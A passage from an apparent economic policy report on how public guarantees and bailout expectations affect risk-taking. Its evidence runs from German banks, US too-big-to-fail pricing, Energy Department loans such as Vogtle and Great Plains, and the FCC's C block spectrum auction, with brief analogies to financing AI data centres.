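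The pattern was strongest among the Landesbanken whose credit ratings stood to fall most without the guarantee. Those facing a downgrade of four or more steps lent to riskier companies than the rest did, at lower interest rates, and increased their bond issuance the most. This makes it less likely that Landesbanken took more risk for some unrelated reason, such as a change in which companies wanted loans.

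The savings banks had the same four-year transition, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. They relied mostly on customer deposits, which were insured anyway, whereas Landesbanken borrowed heavily in bond markets and had more to gain from stockpiling guaranteed debt. Size probably mattered too. The average savings bank had assets of €1.8 billion, too little for anyone to expect a rescue on systemic grounds. Landesbanken were large and still state-owned, and Fischer and colleagues describe the change as replacing a written guarantee with a weaker, implicit one.

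They conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when ending a guarantee. The same problem could arise if a government announced several years ahead that it would stop guaranteeing loans for data centres. Developers would have a reason to borrow as much as possible before the deadline, and lenders would have no more reason than before to check the projects.

### Protected banks and their competitors

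The savings-bank result seems to conflict with the 30-country comparison by Gropp and colleagues, which found extra risk mainly at the competitors of protected banks. Problem loans averaged 2.8% of a bank's assets, and were 0.56 percentage points higher when protected rivals' market share was ten percentage points higher. Once the researchers allowed for the type of bank, the protected banks looked somewhat safer than others in that they held fewer risky assets and more assets they could sell quickly.

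The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different banks. Savings banks are publicly owned, and in the 30-country study, protected public banks were the exception and did take more risk. A guarantee adds charter value, which may restrain private owners more than it restrains a local government, particularly as German law requires savings banks to serve the common good by giving local people and firms easy access to credit.

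The savings banks' rivals in Germany became riskier after 2001, although they should have become safer if guarantees push competitors into risk by squeezing their profits. The recession or the arrival of customers whom the savings banks had rejected may have outweighed any relief from competition.

The 30-country study had to convert a rating agency's descriptions into numbers, a step it calls somewhat arbitrary. For example, it treated a "moderate" probability of support as a 50% chance of rescue. It also assumed that unrated private banks had no chance of rescue unless their parent bank had one. A second method, based on different ratings, produced broadly similar protection scores for most countries, but Belgium's score fell from 68% to 33%.

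### Banks that could expect a rescue

Banks are usually rescued after they get into trouble, which can result from recklessness or bad luck, so counting rescues cannot show whether expecting one encouraged risk. *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011) approached this problem in two steps, using records of all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. The rescues in the study came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the government.

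Dam and Koetter first estimated what made a distressed bank more likely to be rescued. Rescues were less common around state elections, for example, and more common in states where the funds had often stepped in the year before. They used these patterns to estimate every bank's chance of rescue, including healthy banks, and tested whether banks with a higher chance of rescue were more likely to get into distress.

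When a bank's expected chance of rescue rose from 38% to 89%, its yearly probability of distress rose from 6.2% to 9.9%. The published version of the study, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, gives a slightly smaller increase, from 6.6% to 9.4%. Even by that estimate, expecting a rescue made distress about two-fifths more likely.

This estimate is valid only if elections and the other regional factors affect risk solely through their effect on rescues. There is some reason to doubt this. Fischer and colleagues cite work by Dinc, who found that government-owned banks lend more in election years, and about a fifth of German banks at the time were savings banks owned by local governments. Lending more could change a bank's risk regardless of whether it expects an insurance fund to rescue it.

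Another difficulty is that the study counts a bank as distressed if it received a rescue or had to merge with a healthier one. A region whose fund helped banks at the first sign of trouble would record more distress even if its banks were no more reckless. Dam and Koetter therefore tried measures that do not depend on a fund's decision. Banks with a better chance of rescue also had more bad loans and a thinner cushion against losses relative to the volatility of their profits, though their core capital was no lower.

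Dam and Koetter also tested whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissal, weakened it, and financial penalties did so to a lesser extent. Warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not weaken it.

### Bank aid and deposit insurance in the United States

In the autumn of 2008, the US Treasury began to buy shares in banks that applied for aid. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared banks the government approved with banks it turned down. Approved banks went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities. They mostly did so within categories that capital rules treated as equally risky, so they looked safer by their official capital ratios even as their risk of default increased.

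Because the government did not choose banks at random, Duchin and Sosyura used political connections based on a bank's location to help predict whether it would be approved. Approved banks received both money from the programme and a sign that the government might help them again, and this method cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

Forssbæck and Nielsen studied how the aid affected lenders to 123 US bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013. They looked at subordinated debt, whose holders have a strong reason to monitor a bank's risk because they take losses before its other creditors. These investors charged riskier banks more, but the difference was smaller when a rescue looked more likely. The effect of a likely rescue disappeared when they excluded the largest banks, so investors seem to have expected help mainly for banks that were too big to fail.

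Small banks can also change their behaviour if the protection is explicit. Before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, several US states insured deposits at some of their banks. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) compares these banks with uninsured ones nearby. When world farm prices rose during the First World War, insured banks took on more risk of insolvency and competed aggressively for their uninsured neighbours' deposits. Depositors had restrained banks by moving their money away from weak ones, and insurance removed their reason to do so. This is closer than the 2008 programme to a test of protection alone, because the insured banks did not receive new capital. However, they were small banks in farming areas, with much weaker supervision than banks have now.

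### How borrowing costs reveal an expected rescue

All these studies start from a rescue or a guarantee that somebody recorded. An implicit guarantee leaves no such record, so economists look for it in the interest that lenders charge. If they worry only about losing their money, the extra interest they want above the riskless rate is roughly

s = p × L × (1 − π)

where s is the extra interest, p the chance that the borrower becomes insolvent in a year, L the share of their money that lenders would lose without a rescue, and π the chance of a rescue that repays them in full. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of insolvency and its lenders would lose 60% of their money. Without any hope of rescue, they would charge an extra 1.2%, or 120 basis points. If they charge only 30, they are behaving as if the chance of a rescue were 75%.

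This estimate depends on the accuracy of the other numbers. If the true chance of insolvency were 1%, the same 30 basis points would imply a 50% chance of rescue. Researchers therefore need a measure of insolvency risk that the hope of rescue does not distort too much, and they usually get it from stock market data. Rescues in 2008 and 2009 generally repaid lenders but wiped out shareholders, so share prices should reflect the danger of insolvency even when lenders feel safe.

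Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, measures p from put options on bank shares, which become very valuable if the shares collapse. He then compares p with the price of credit default swaps, which compensate a lender if a borrower defaults, to find the loss that lenders expected from an insolvency. This expected loss was about 10% before the financial crisis and 40% during it, and it stayed near 30% for much of the 2010s. These figures are not quite forecasts, because investors pay extra for protection against bad times, so probabilities taken from market prices tend to overstate how often bad events will happen.

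Lenders could expect larger losses because they think a rescue is less likely or because a failed bank's assets would be worth less. Falasconi separates the two with a model of how banks respond. Both make debt more expensive in the model, but banks respond to a lower chance of rescue by borrowing less, which makes them less likely to fail, while deteriorating assets make failure more likely. After 2010, US banks paid more to borrow while their measured risk of default fell, which suggests that lenders thought a rescue was less likely.

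He estimates that the extra interest on large US banks' unsecured debt rose by 34 basis points from the years before 2008 to the years after 2010. Lower expectations of a rescue added 28 points and weaker finances added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 12. The reliability of this breakdown depends on the model used to produce it.

### Whether reforms weakened too big to fail

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US regulators new powers to impose losses on a failing bank's lenders instead of on taxpayers. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, find that investors responded at least somewhat. After the 2008 financial crisis, the largest US banks paid about 170% more for wholesale debt (borrowing from professional investors rather than ordinary depositors) than they would have before the crisis at the same risk of insolvency.

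The chance of rescue itself seems to have changed less. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that before the crisis investors saw about a 5% chance that the government would let one of six giant banks fail. That rose to about 10% after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20%. On average, the model still implies an 87% chance of rescue.

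*Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020), an earlier version of the same research, reported that the chance of rescue had fallen from 65% to about 20%, which would mean the problem was largely solved. The published figures are very different and suggest that most of the problem remains.

The two versions agree more closely than they seem to, because borrowing costs in the formula are proportional to the chance of *no* rescue. That chance rose from 35% to 80% in the earlier version, or 2.3 times, and from 5% to about 13% in the published one, or 2.6 times. Prices are a fairly good measure of how much lenders' expectations have changed, but a much poorer measure of their level. Estimating the level requires knowing how much lenders would lose if a bank failed without a rescue, and very few banks of this size have ever failed that way. It is safer to conclude that the reforms and the experience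 of the crisis weakened lenders' belief that these banks were too big to fail than to quote any particular chance of rescue.

It is also hard to tell which event changed investors' minds. Duffie credits both the new rules and the US government's decision not to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. But Hett and Schmidt, who studied how closely the prices of firms' debt and shares moved together, found that lenders' discipline weakened after the rescue of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, and almost vanished after Lehman failed. Governments rescued many other banks in the months that followed, so lenders had good reason at the time to think Lehman would be the exception. Refusing to rescue one bank may do little for discipline if the damage makes governments more likely to rescue the next.

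Banks became more cautious as their protection weakened. Duffie writes that losing cheap funding made the largest US banks much less eager to grow. Before the crisis, the subsidy on their debt had been worth about 31% of the market value of their shares. Falasconi notes that banks also withdrew from riskier businesses such as lending to heavily indebted companies. Banks required more compensation for risk, and he attributes roughly half of that increase to lower hopes of rescue and most of the rest to tighter regulation. Because hopes of rescue and regulation changed at about the same time, this period is a weaker test of guarantees than the German decision of 2001.

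### From banks to AI companies

The bank studies measure financial risk rather than safety risk. They help explain how guarantees affect lending and investment, but banks differ from most other companies in two relevant ways.

Banks run on far more debt than most other companies. German savings banks had capital worth only 4.3% of their assets before 2001, so their owners had little of their own money at risk, and a guarantee covered almost all the rest of the banks' funding. By contrast, debt averaged between a quarter and a third of assets at the large German companies in Fischer and colleagues' sample. The owners of such a company would bear most of the loss from a failed gamble even if the government guaranteed all its debt. Some AI infrastructure is financed more like a bank. A special-purpose vehicle that borrows most of the cost of a data centre has little of its owners' money in it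 relative to its debt, even if the technology company that rents the building owes very little.

A bank's depositors can also withdraw their money overnight, and its short-term lenders can refuse to renew their loans. One Landesbank's investment vehicle relied on short-term debt for 99.7% of its funding. When such lenders panic, a government may have only a weekend to decide on a rescue, and the panic may spread to other banks if it refuses. A lender who has made a ten-year loan to a data centre cannot demand the money back because of bad news. If the borrower fails, a bankruptcy court can take months to sell the buildings or find a new operator while the servers keep running. The government then has more time to decide and can more easily refuse a rescue, so lenders have less reason to count on one. Consistent with this, Hett and Schmidt found no comparable loss of discipline among lenders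 to non-financial companies during the 2008 crisis.

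## What the records of public energy lending show

A data centre has more in common with a power plant than with a bank. Owners of data centres and power plants borrow for many years against one large asset that they cannot move, and spend most of the money before they know how much customers will pay. The US government has backed loans for energy projects since at least 1982, and its auditors have followed many of them closely. Their reports are good evidence of who paid when a project went wrong, but weaker evidence of moral hazard, because they seldom show what the owners would have done without public money.

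### How the Energy Department makes a loan

Since 2005, the Department of Energy (DOE) has made and guaranteed loans to projects that private lenders cannot or will not finance. By September 2024, it had issued $43.9 billion in loans and guarantees. In 2021 and 2022, Congress raised the department's lending limit from about $40 billion to more than $400 billion. Some of the newest loans help meet demand from data centres.

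The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the Department of Energy approves loans in *DOE Loan Programs* (2025). Staff first decide whether a project is eligible and likely to work. They then do due diligence, a detailed check of its finances, technology and legal position, usually with a report from an independent engineer. This stage takes a median of almost a year. Staff give the project a credit rating and negotiate the loan's size, interest rate, repayment period and any fees. The White House budget office reviews the estimated cost, the Treasury reviews the transaction and a departmental board votes on it before the energy secretary decides. A successful applicant receives a conditional commitment, and can draw the money only after it meets the conditions and signs a final agreement.

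Every project must have a reasonable prospect of repaying the loan. In practice, staff use a CCC+ rating as an adjustable minimum. The department's documents equate that rating with a 49% chance of default within ten years.

A guarantee under the 2005 law can cover up to 80% of a project's construction cost, but the owners need not provide the other 20% themselves. The Center for American Progress Action Fund points out that for nuclear plants, some of it could come from other loans or from electricity customers who pay higher bills before the reactor opens. Owners with less of their own money at stake have more to gain from taking risks.

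### Estimating the cost in advance

The credit subsidy is the expected lifetime cost to the government of a loan or guarantee, after fees and recoveries. If the department guarantees a $100 million loan, estimates a 20% chance of default and expects to recover 55% of the money after a default, its expected loss is 20% of $45 million, or $9 million, ignoring interest and timing. The calculated subsidy is zero if the borrower pays a $9 million fee, and $7 million if it pays $2 million. At the 49% chance of default associated with a CCC+ rating, the expected loss would be about $22 million.

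*Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (Kiska and Lucas, 2011), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), examined how well this method worked for reactors. Nuclear borrowers had to pay a fee equal to the full estimated cost of their guarantees, so the federal budget recorded the guarantees as costing nothing. If the estimate proved too low, taxpayers would cover the difference.

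The budget rules also leave out the extra amount a private guarantor would charge because companies default most often in recessions, when losses hurt taxpayers most. For loans rated between A and BB, Kiska and Lucas put the cost of a guarantee at 1% to 6% of the loan under the budget rules and 9% to 21% at a market price. In 2010 the department offered an $8.33 billion guarantee for two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. At those rates, the fee would be $83 million to $500 million under the budget rules and $750 million to $1.75 billion at a market price. Press reports put the fee on offer at $42 million to $125 million. The department and the borrowers argued over the fee for four years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *DOE Loan Guarantee Program* (2017).

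The difficulty was partly that nobody knew how likely a default was. In 2003, CBO judged the risk of default on a nuclear loan guarantee to be "well above 50 percent". According to the Center for American Progress, CBO later put the appropriate fee at 30% of the loan, while the industry wanted to pay 1% or less. Steven Chu, then energy secretary, told reporters that he did not know of the CBO report and believed the chance of default was "far less than that" (Mother Jones, 2010). For comparison, about 20% of corporate bonds rated BB default within 15 years, and 3% of those rated A.

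An inaccurate fee also affects who borrows. The department started from the same 55% recovery rate for every project, although a half-built reactor with no other business behind it might be worth almost nothing after a default. Companies that know their projects are riskier than the department believes will accept the fee, while those with safer projects may decline, a problem economists call adverse selection. GAO had warned of a similar problem in 2008. Constellation Energy turned down a guarantee for a Maryland reactor in 2010 and blamed the fee, though forecasts of the region's demand for power had also fallen. Adverse selection can fill a portfolio with risky projects without making any company more reckless, so it is a reason to expect losses but not evidence of moral hazard.

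The offer of cheap credit also produced few reactors. By April 2011, 17 companies had applied for $188 billion of guarantees for 14 nuclear plants, but only Vogtle was close to an agreement. Kiska and Lucas note that a guarantee may not be enough to make a plant profitable. This weakens the third link of the argument, that cheaper finance leads to more building.

### The loss record

EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE's Loan Authority* (2026) puts the programme's lifetime loss rate at around 2%, comparable to commercial banks' losses on much less risky lending. The programme's defenders also point to projects the loans helped build. The department financed Tesla's first large factory, and Tesla repaid the loan nine years early. It also lent $4.6 billion to the first five American solar farms larger than 100 megawatts and guaranteed $12 billion for the Vogtle nuclear plant, according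 to EFI Foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs*.

The best-known failure is Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in September 2011 after receiving a $535 million guaranteed loan. Citizens Against Government Waste's *DOE’s Green Loan Programs Waste More Green than They Create* lists Abound Solar, Beacon Power, Fisker and Vehicle Production Group as other early defaults. The five together cost about $807 million. The programme's designers expected some borrowers with new technologies to go bankrupt, so blaming the guarantees would require evidence that Solyndra took risks that similar solar companies without guarantees avoided.

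Overall, the early loans did better than officials had forecast. Herbert Allison, a former Treasury official who reviewed them for the White House after Solyndra failed, expected losses of nearly $3 billion, compared with the $10 billion Congress had originally expected (pv magazine's *Obama is not a 'loss leader', according to independent audit*). GAO found that the Energy Department's estimate of the credit subsidy, which is the loans' cost under the budget rules, had fallen from $4.5 billion to $2.2 billion by November 2014.

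The loans were not profitable, however. In 2014 the department announced that it had earned $810 million in interest, more than its expected losses of $780 million, but a government that borrows the money it lends cannot count all the interest as profit. Fox News pointed out that the department's comparison omitted the credit subsidy, and that including it turned the gain into a cost of more than $2 billion.

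The loss rate is also a poor test of moral hazard. The department screens its borrowers, so its losses could stay low even if guarantees led every borrower to take somewhat more risk. By September 2024, ten of the applications it had received since 2016 had led to a loan or guarantee, while 151 were inactive because the department had rejected them or put them on hold, or because the applicants had given up. Applicants that narrowly missed a loan and built anyway would be a better comparison group than commercial banks, which finance different projects on different terms.

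Recent lending makes the loss rate look better because new loans add to the total before they have had time to fail. PV Tech's *Solyndra who?* reported losses of just under 2.3% in 2014, when the Department of Energy had lent about $35 billion. ClearPath, an energy policy group, puts losses at 1.1% of the money paid out by September 2025. Growth in lending would explain most of that fall, because the $807 million from the five early defaults is 2.3% of $35 billion but only 0.9% of the $94 billion in loans and guarantees that the department had issued by then. More than half of the $94 billion was at most a year old. In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was restructuring, revising or cancelling more than $83 billion of the previous administration's loans and commitments, so the final record of that lending will depend partly on decisions made since.

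Large loans also dominate a loss rate measured in dollars. The early record looks worse by number of projects. Five borrowers defaulted, and the portfolio covered 30 projects in 2015, so roughly one project in six or seven failed, depending on whether those 30 include the failures. Vogtle alone accounts for up to $12 billion of guarantees, and it counts as a complete success in the loss rate because the department has not lost money on it.

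### Who paid for Vogtle

Southern Company, which owns the utility Georgia Power, applied with its partners for a federal guarantee in 2008. They expected the two reactors to cost $14.3 billion and to open in 2016 and 2017, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2019). The reactors opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, nearly two and a half times the estimate, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. AP News' *Georgia nuclear rebirth arrives 7 years late* (2023) puts the owners' share at $31 billion. Another $3.7 billion came from Toshiba, which paid the owners to be released from its guarantee of the fixed price promised by its subsidiary Westinghouse, the contractor. Westinghouse had gone bankrupt in 2017 when costs overran.

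Georgia Power owns 45.7% of the reactors, and its construction and capital costs came to just over $10 billion. WNEG Radio's *Georgia Power Ratepayers to be on the line for another $7.6B* reported that the company absorbed at least $2.6 billion of this under a 2023 settlement with the state regulator's staff. Customers are paying the other $7.56 billion. They had already paid about $3.5 billion in financing costs through a charge on their bills. The regulator's staff put customers' total at $12.43 billion, including taxes and replacement fuel, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The average household was expected to have paid $926 by the time the second reactor opened, about twice as much as if the project had finished on time. Most of the other owners supply cooperatives or towns, which have no outside shareholders to share the loss.

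Georgia Power therefore had less reason to control costs than a company that must pay for its own overruns. A regulated utility earns a return on the capital it invests, so an overrun can raise its profits if the regulator approves the spending. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that, early in the project, the Georgia regulator rejected a plan to cut the company's profit margin if Vogtle ran more than $300 million over budget. In return, the company agreed to let the regulator re-examine costs it had already approved.

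The company did face some risk. A filing by Georgia Power (2022) acknowledges that the regulator had accepted only $7.3 billion of capital costs as reasonable and postponed its decision on the rest. The company kept building without knowing who would pay for the excess, and its shareholders ended up paying much of it. Even so, CRG, which represents utility customers, objected that the settlement conflicted with the regulator's duty to examine objectively who should pay for the overruns.

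It is hard to attribute any of this to the federal guarantee. Customers were obliged to pay, which protected Georgia Power's shareholders more directly than the guarantee did and also made the federal loans safer. The department offered its guarantee in 2010 but did not complete the first one until 2014, when construction was well under way. Reactors also overran their budgets long before the programme existed. The first two at Vogtle, built in the 1980s, were supposed to cost less than $1 billion each and ended up costing nearly $9 billion. Kiska and Lucas cite a study of 117 nuclear plants that private American companies began in the 1960s and 1970s. The companies cancelled 48 of them, and almost all ran far over budget. Bondholders rarely lost money, because shareholders, customers and the government bore most of the cost. Vogtle's overrun by itself shows only that reactors are hard to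 build, although the owners of many older plants could also charge customers for their mistakes.

One part of the story does resemble moral hazard. Kiska and Lucas warned in 2011 that if a reactor ran over budget, the government might be the only lender willing to help finish it, so owners might count on more federal support than the written guarantee provided. After Westinghouse went bankrupt, the department increased its guarantees for Vogtle from $8.33 billion to as much as $12 billion. Owners of a future project could reasonably expect a similar increase. It is not known whether Vogtle's owners had expected theirs and took more risk as a result.

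### Why the owners of Great Plains walked away

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota was the first in the United States to make natural gas from coal on a commercial scale. Five pipeline companies planned it through subsidiaries after the gas shortages of the 1970s. In January 1982 the Energy Department guaranteed a loan from the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, for up to 75% of the cost.

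*Great Plains Gasification Assocs. v. Comm'r* (2006), a US Tax Court opinion by Judge Thornton, sets out the loan's terms. The owners had to put in $1 for every $3 they borrowed. If they defaulted, the government could take the plant but generally could not pursue the parent companies for the rest of the debt, which made the loan nonrecourse. Before the plant formally entered service, the owners could also stop contributing on 14 days' notice if its prospects fell below agreed levels. GAO's *Economics of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1983) reported that the owners could expect to earn about 20% a year on their investment over 20 years if energy prices held up.

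The owners finished the plant on time for $2.07 billion, below the original maximum estimate of $2.76 billion. But the contracts tied the price of its gas to the prices of other fuels, which were falling. According to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), the owners had forecast in 1982 that they would sell gas for $15.48 per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) in 1990. By May 1985 their forecast was $4.47. They had originally expected a profit of $2.2 billion by 1996 and now expected a loss of $2.8 billion.

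The owners had warned in November 1983 that they might leave unless they got more help. The warning mattered because the department had no money set aside to finish the plant itself. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body, negotiated several packages of price support, the last worth up to $720 million. It estimated in April 1984 that the owners would earn more over the plant's life without the aid (19% a year) than with it (14%), because the aid required them to invest more and share profits. They wanted it anyway, to reduce their losses in the first ten years, according to GAO's *Status Of The Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1985). Prices kept falling, and on 30 July 1985 the energy secretary rejected the final package. The owners left on 1 August and defaulted on $1.54 billion.

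Their limited liability explains the choice. They had already spent about $540 million, which they could not get back by leaving. They expected that staying without more aid would cost their parent companies $896 million after tax over the next ten years, and that the plant would earn back only a little of that by 2009. If they left, they would lose the plant but would not have to repay the loan.

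GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) valued the winning offer for the plant in 1988 at only about $203 million. If the owners had been liable for the whole debt, those who left would still have owed more than $1.3 billion after the sale, so on these figures they would have lost less by staying. This comparison is rough because it mixes sums from different years and ignores the substantial tax consequences of a default. Foreclosure gave the owners more than $1 billion of taxable income and took away some of their earlier tax credits, according to Martin's *A Foreclosure Sale* (2007). Leaving also meant immediate losses of $60 million for Pacific Lighting and $91 million for Transco Energy, two of the parent companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Owners of Coal Gasification Plant Default*.

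The government kept the Great Plains plant running, and over the next three and a quarter years the plant's revenue exceeded its operating expenses by $110 million. It could cover its running costs but not its debt. A local power cooperative bought the plant, paying $85 million at the sale and agreeing to share some future revenue. The guarantee had cost the department $1.64 billion, about twice as much as the five early defaults under the current programme, even before adjusting for inflation. The current programme's 2% loss rate covers only lending since 2005, so it excludes Great Plains.

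This is the clearest case in the energy records of protection changing owners' behavior. It made them more willing to abandon the project once it was losing money, and it made their threat to leave credible when they sought more aid. It probably also led them to build the plant, since the department had judged that they would not take part without the guarantee. There is no sign that it made them build the plant carelessly, and officials had shared their optimism about energy prices.

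Nonrecourse lending is also common without government involvement. Kiska and Lucas report that after a default, lenders to single projects have recovered 72% of their money on average, compared with 37% for holders of ordinary unsecured corporate bonds. Private lenders can make such loans safely if they choose projects carefully. Great Plains was riskier than most because it used technology unproven at that scale and depended on high energy prices.

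| | Vogtle reactors 3 and 4 | Great Plains |
|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | $14.3 billion | Up to $2.76 billion |
| Final cost | About $35 billion | $2.07 billion |
| Completion | About seven years late | On time |
| Price of the output | Regulators let Georgia Power charge customers for most of its costs | Followed the prices of other fuels |
| Federal guarantee | Up to $12 billion | $1.54 billion borrowed |
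| Who bore most of the loss | Electricity customers | Taxpayers, then the owners |

The better-run project cost taxpayers far more. A lender's losses depend on both how well the borrower builds and who has promised to pay. A borrower could also open a data centre on time and within budget and still default if demand for computing fell, unless a tenant with enough money had to keep paying rent.

### How well the department watched its borrowers

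A lender can limit moral hazard by monitoring what borrowers do with the money. According to GAO, the department made loans and paid out funds from 2009 to 2013, a period that included the five defaults, without a fully developed monitoring system. Its loan office was still working out its staffing, software and procedures.

GAO found problems again in 2025, this time in how the department reviewed applications. It found 11 places where official guidance referred to templates or documents that did not exist or that staff no longer used. It also examined the files of 23 applications and found some documents missing or incomplete and others containing errors. The office had meanwhile become much busier. In the last three months of 2024 it completed 11 loans and guarantees worth $24.4 billion, about half the value of everything its five current programmes had ever completed.

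These lapses gave borrowers more opportunity to take risks at public expense. GAO did not establish that borrowers used this opportunity, because it was auditing the department's conduct. Good monitoring probably would not have saved Great Plains, where GAO reported on the project every six months and everyone could see that energy prices were falling.

Even an attentive lender might care little about safety. Kiska and Lucas concluded that the possibility of a serious nuclear accident has little effect on the cost of a guarantee. Such accidents are very unlikely, and a guarantor can lose no more than the debt, however much the public is harmed. A lender to an AI developer would be in a similar position. It would have a reason to prevent accidents that could bankrupt the borrower, but no financial reason to care whether the harm to other people was equal to the loan or a hundred times as large.

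## What telecom shows, with and without public finance

In 1996 the US government lent companies money to buy mobile phone licences that it was auctioning, whereas the Energy Department lends to companies that want to build something. The 1996 loans helped to decide who won the auction and how much the winners promised to pay.

### An auction on credit

In 1993 Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to auction radio licences, and told it to give small businesses a chance to win them. The FCC reserved one set of frequencies, the C block, for companies with yearly revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. Winners paid 10% of their bids in cash and owed the rest over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. They paid the Treasury's own borrowing rate, far less than a start-up would pay elsewhere.

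Bidders in the FCC's C block auction promised $10.2 billion. *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction* (Moore, 1997), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put this at about $45 for each person living in the areas covered. A year earlier, large companies had paid about $15 a person in cash for similar licences in the A and B blocks. Moore reports that the low-interest credit was worth a discount of about 40%, so private investors would have valued the C block price at closer to $25. The low interest rate therefore accounts for about $20 of the $30 gap, even if every bidder intended to pay.

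The other $10 is harder to explain. John DeFeo, whose company dropped out of the bidding, blamed both "too much demand for too little supply" and the "soft" money that the FCC's payment plan had created, according to RCR Wireless' *Can C-Block Winners Now Afford to Build Out Their PCS Networks?* (1996). Some of the smaller winners paid roughly as much per person as the A and B block winners had, but the three largest, which accounted for over 70% of the money, paid nearly $47.

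### Why the poorest bidder can win

A bidder that can default does not have to pay for a licence that turns out to be worthless, so it can afford to bid more. *High Bids and Broke Winners* (Zheng, 2001) shows that the bidder with the least money can win as a result. In its model, a licence is worth the same to every bidder, and bidders differ only in how much money they have, which is also the most they can lose.

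Suppose a licence has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth 80 on average. One bidder has 10 and another has 60, and each must borrow whatever it bids beyond its own money. After the auction, the winner learns what the licence is worth. If it is worth 100, the winner pays its bid plus interest. If it is worth nothing, the winner defaults and loses all its money.

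The poor bidder has less to lose from a default, but it must borrow more and so pays more interest. The interest rate determines which effect matters more.

| Highest bid without an expected loss | Bidder with 10 | Bidder with 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest of 10% | 89.5 | 82.7 |
| Interest of 40% | 72.5 | 77.9 |

At 10% interest, a poor bidder that wins at 89.5 pays about 97.5 in total if the licence turns out to be good. It gains 2.5 four times out of five and loses 10 otherwise, so it breaks even on average. The rich bidder would lose 60 on a bad licence, so it cannot match the offer. Both can bid more than the licence is worth on average because the lender bears part of the loss. At 40% interest, the rich bidder wins, and neither can afford to pay 80.

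The general rule follows from the winner's expected profit when it has to borrow:

(1 − θ) × [v − b − r(b − m)] − θ × m

Here θ is the chance that the licence is worthless, v its value otherwise, b the bid, m the bidder's own money and r the interest rate over the whole loan. An extra dollar of its own money saves the bidder r dollars in interest if the licence has value, but costs it a dollar if the licence is worthless. Having more money is therefore a disadvantage whenever r is below θ/(1 − θ), which is 25% in the example.

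When the interest rate is below that threshold, attracting more bidders makes a default more likely, because a larger group will probably include someone with almost nothing to lose. Above the threshold, the richest bidders tend to win, so adding bidders makes a default less likely. Zheng finds that a seller can profit from lending at a modest discount as long as the rate stays above the threshold, because poor bidders push up the price and a rich one usually pays it.

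The interest rate on the C block loans was probably well below the threshold. Zheng measures interest against what bidders could earn on their own savings, and by that standard a loan at the Treasury's rate is nearly free. *The Default-Prone U.S. Toxic Asset Auction Plan* (Zheng, 2009) found a similar danger in a US government plan to lend investors money to buy banks' bad assets.

The model does not account for bidders' disagreement about what licences are worth, or for the fact that real licences are rarely worth nothing. It also assumes that a bidder cannot protect its money by bidding through a subsidiary, which makes it too optimistic about rich bidders. Qualcomm and Sony were among the backers of NextWave, the largest C block winner. But the company that made the bids had been set up for the auction, so these backers could lose only what they had put into it, much like the owners of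 a special-purpose vehicle.

### From NextWave's bid to the Supreme Court

NextWave won 63 C block licences for $4.74 billion, 46% of the total. Together, the C block winners needed another $4 billion to $6 billion from private investors to pay the government and build their networks, but they could not raise it. The second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, went bankrupt in March 1997, and the FCC suspended all the winners' payments.

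Moore warned that reducing the debts would lead future bidders to base their offers partly on the discount they hoped to negotiate afterwards, and licences would go to the best negotiators instead of the best operators. Winners of other auctions who were in no difficulty had already asked for the same relief. The FCC let C block companies resume payments, give up part of their spectrum, return licences under an amnesty or pay early. None of these options allowed a company to keep a licence for less than its full bid, according to the Department of Justice's petition to the Supreme Court in *FCC v. NextWave* (2001).

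NextWave chose none of them and filed for bankruptcy in June 1998, having paid about $500 million. A bankruptcy court found that the licences were worth much less than the company had bid, and cut its $4.74 billion obligation to $1.02 billion. An appeals court reversed the decision. NextWave then offered to pay in full, but the FCC replied that the missed payments had already cancelled the licences. By January 2001, new bidders had offered $15.85 billion for the same spectrum, more than three times NextWave's original price.

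The government never collected that money. In June 2001 another appeals court ruled that the FCC had cancelled the licences illegally. A settlement worth about $16 billion, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles Airwaves Dispute With NextWave*, needed approval from Congress and did not get it. On 27 January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave by eight votes to one, holding that bankruptcy law forbids a government to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has failed to pay a debt that the bankruptcy could cancel. In his dissent, quoted by UPI (2003), Justice Breyer asked why the government alone should be unable to repossess something it had sold on instalments.

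The FCC and NextWave settled in April 2004. The FCC (2004) announced that the government would recover at least $4 billion, but that figure counts the returned spectrum at NextWave's original price. The FCC expected $1.6 billion in cash, including the down payment. NextWave sold some licences for $1.4 billion, about half of which went to the FCC, and began to sell the rest for $3 billion. NextWave had paid about a tenth of its bid, yet it kept its claim to the licences long enough to profit from them.

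### How much of this was moral hazard

The C block is strong evidence that protection from loss encourages risky bids. The bidders chose the price, and the government bore most of the loss if the price was too high. But the FCC also screened badly, checking that bidders were small and requiring only a 10% down payment as evidence that they could pay. Its limit on bidders' assets excluded many of the companies with the most to lose from a default.

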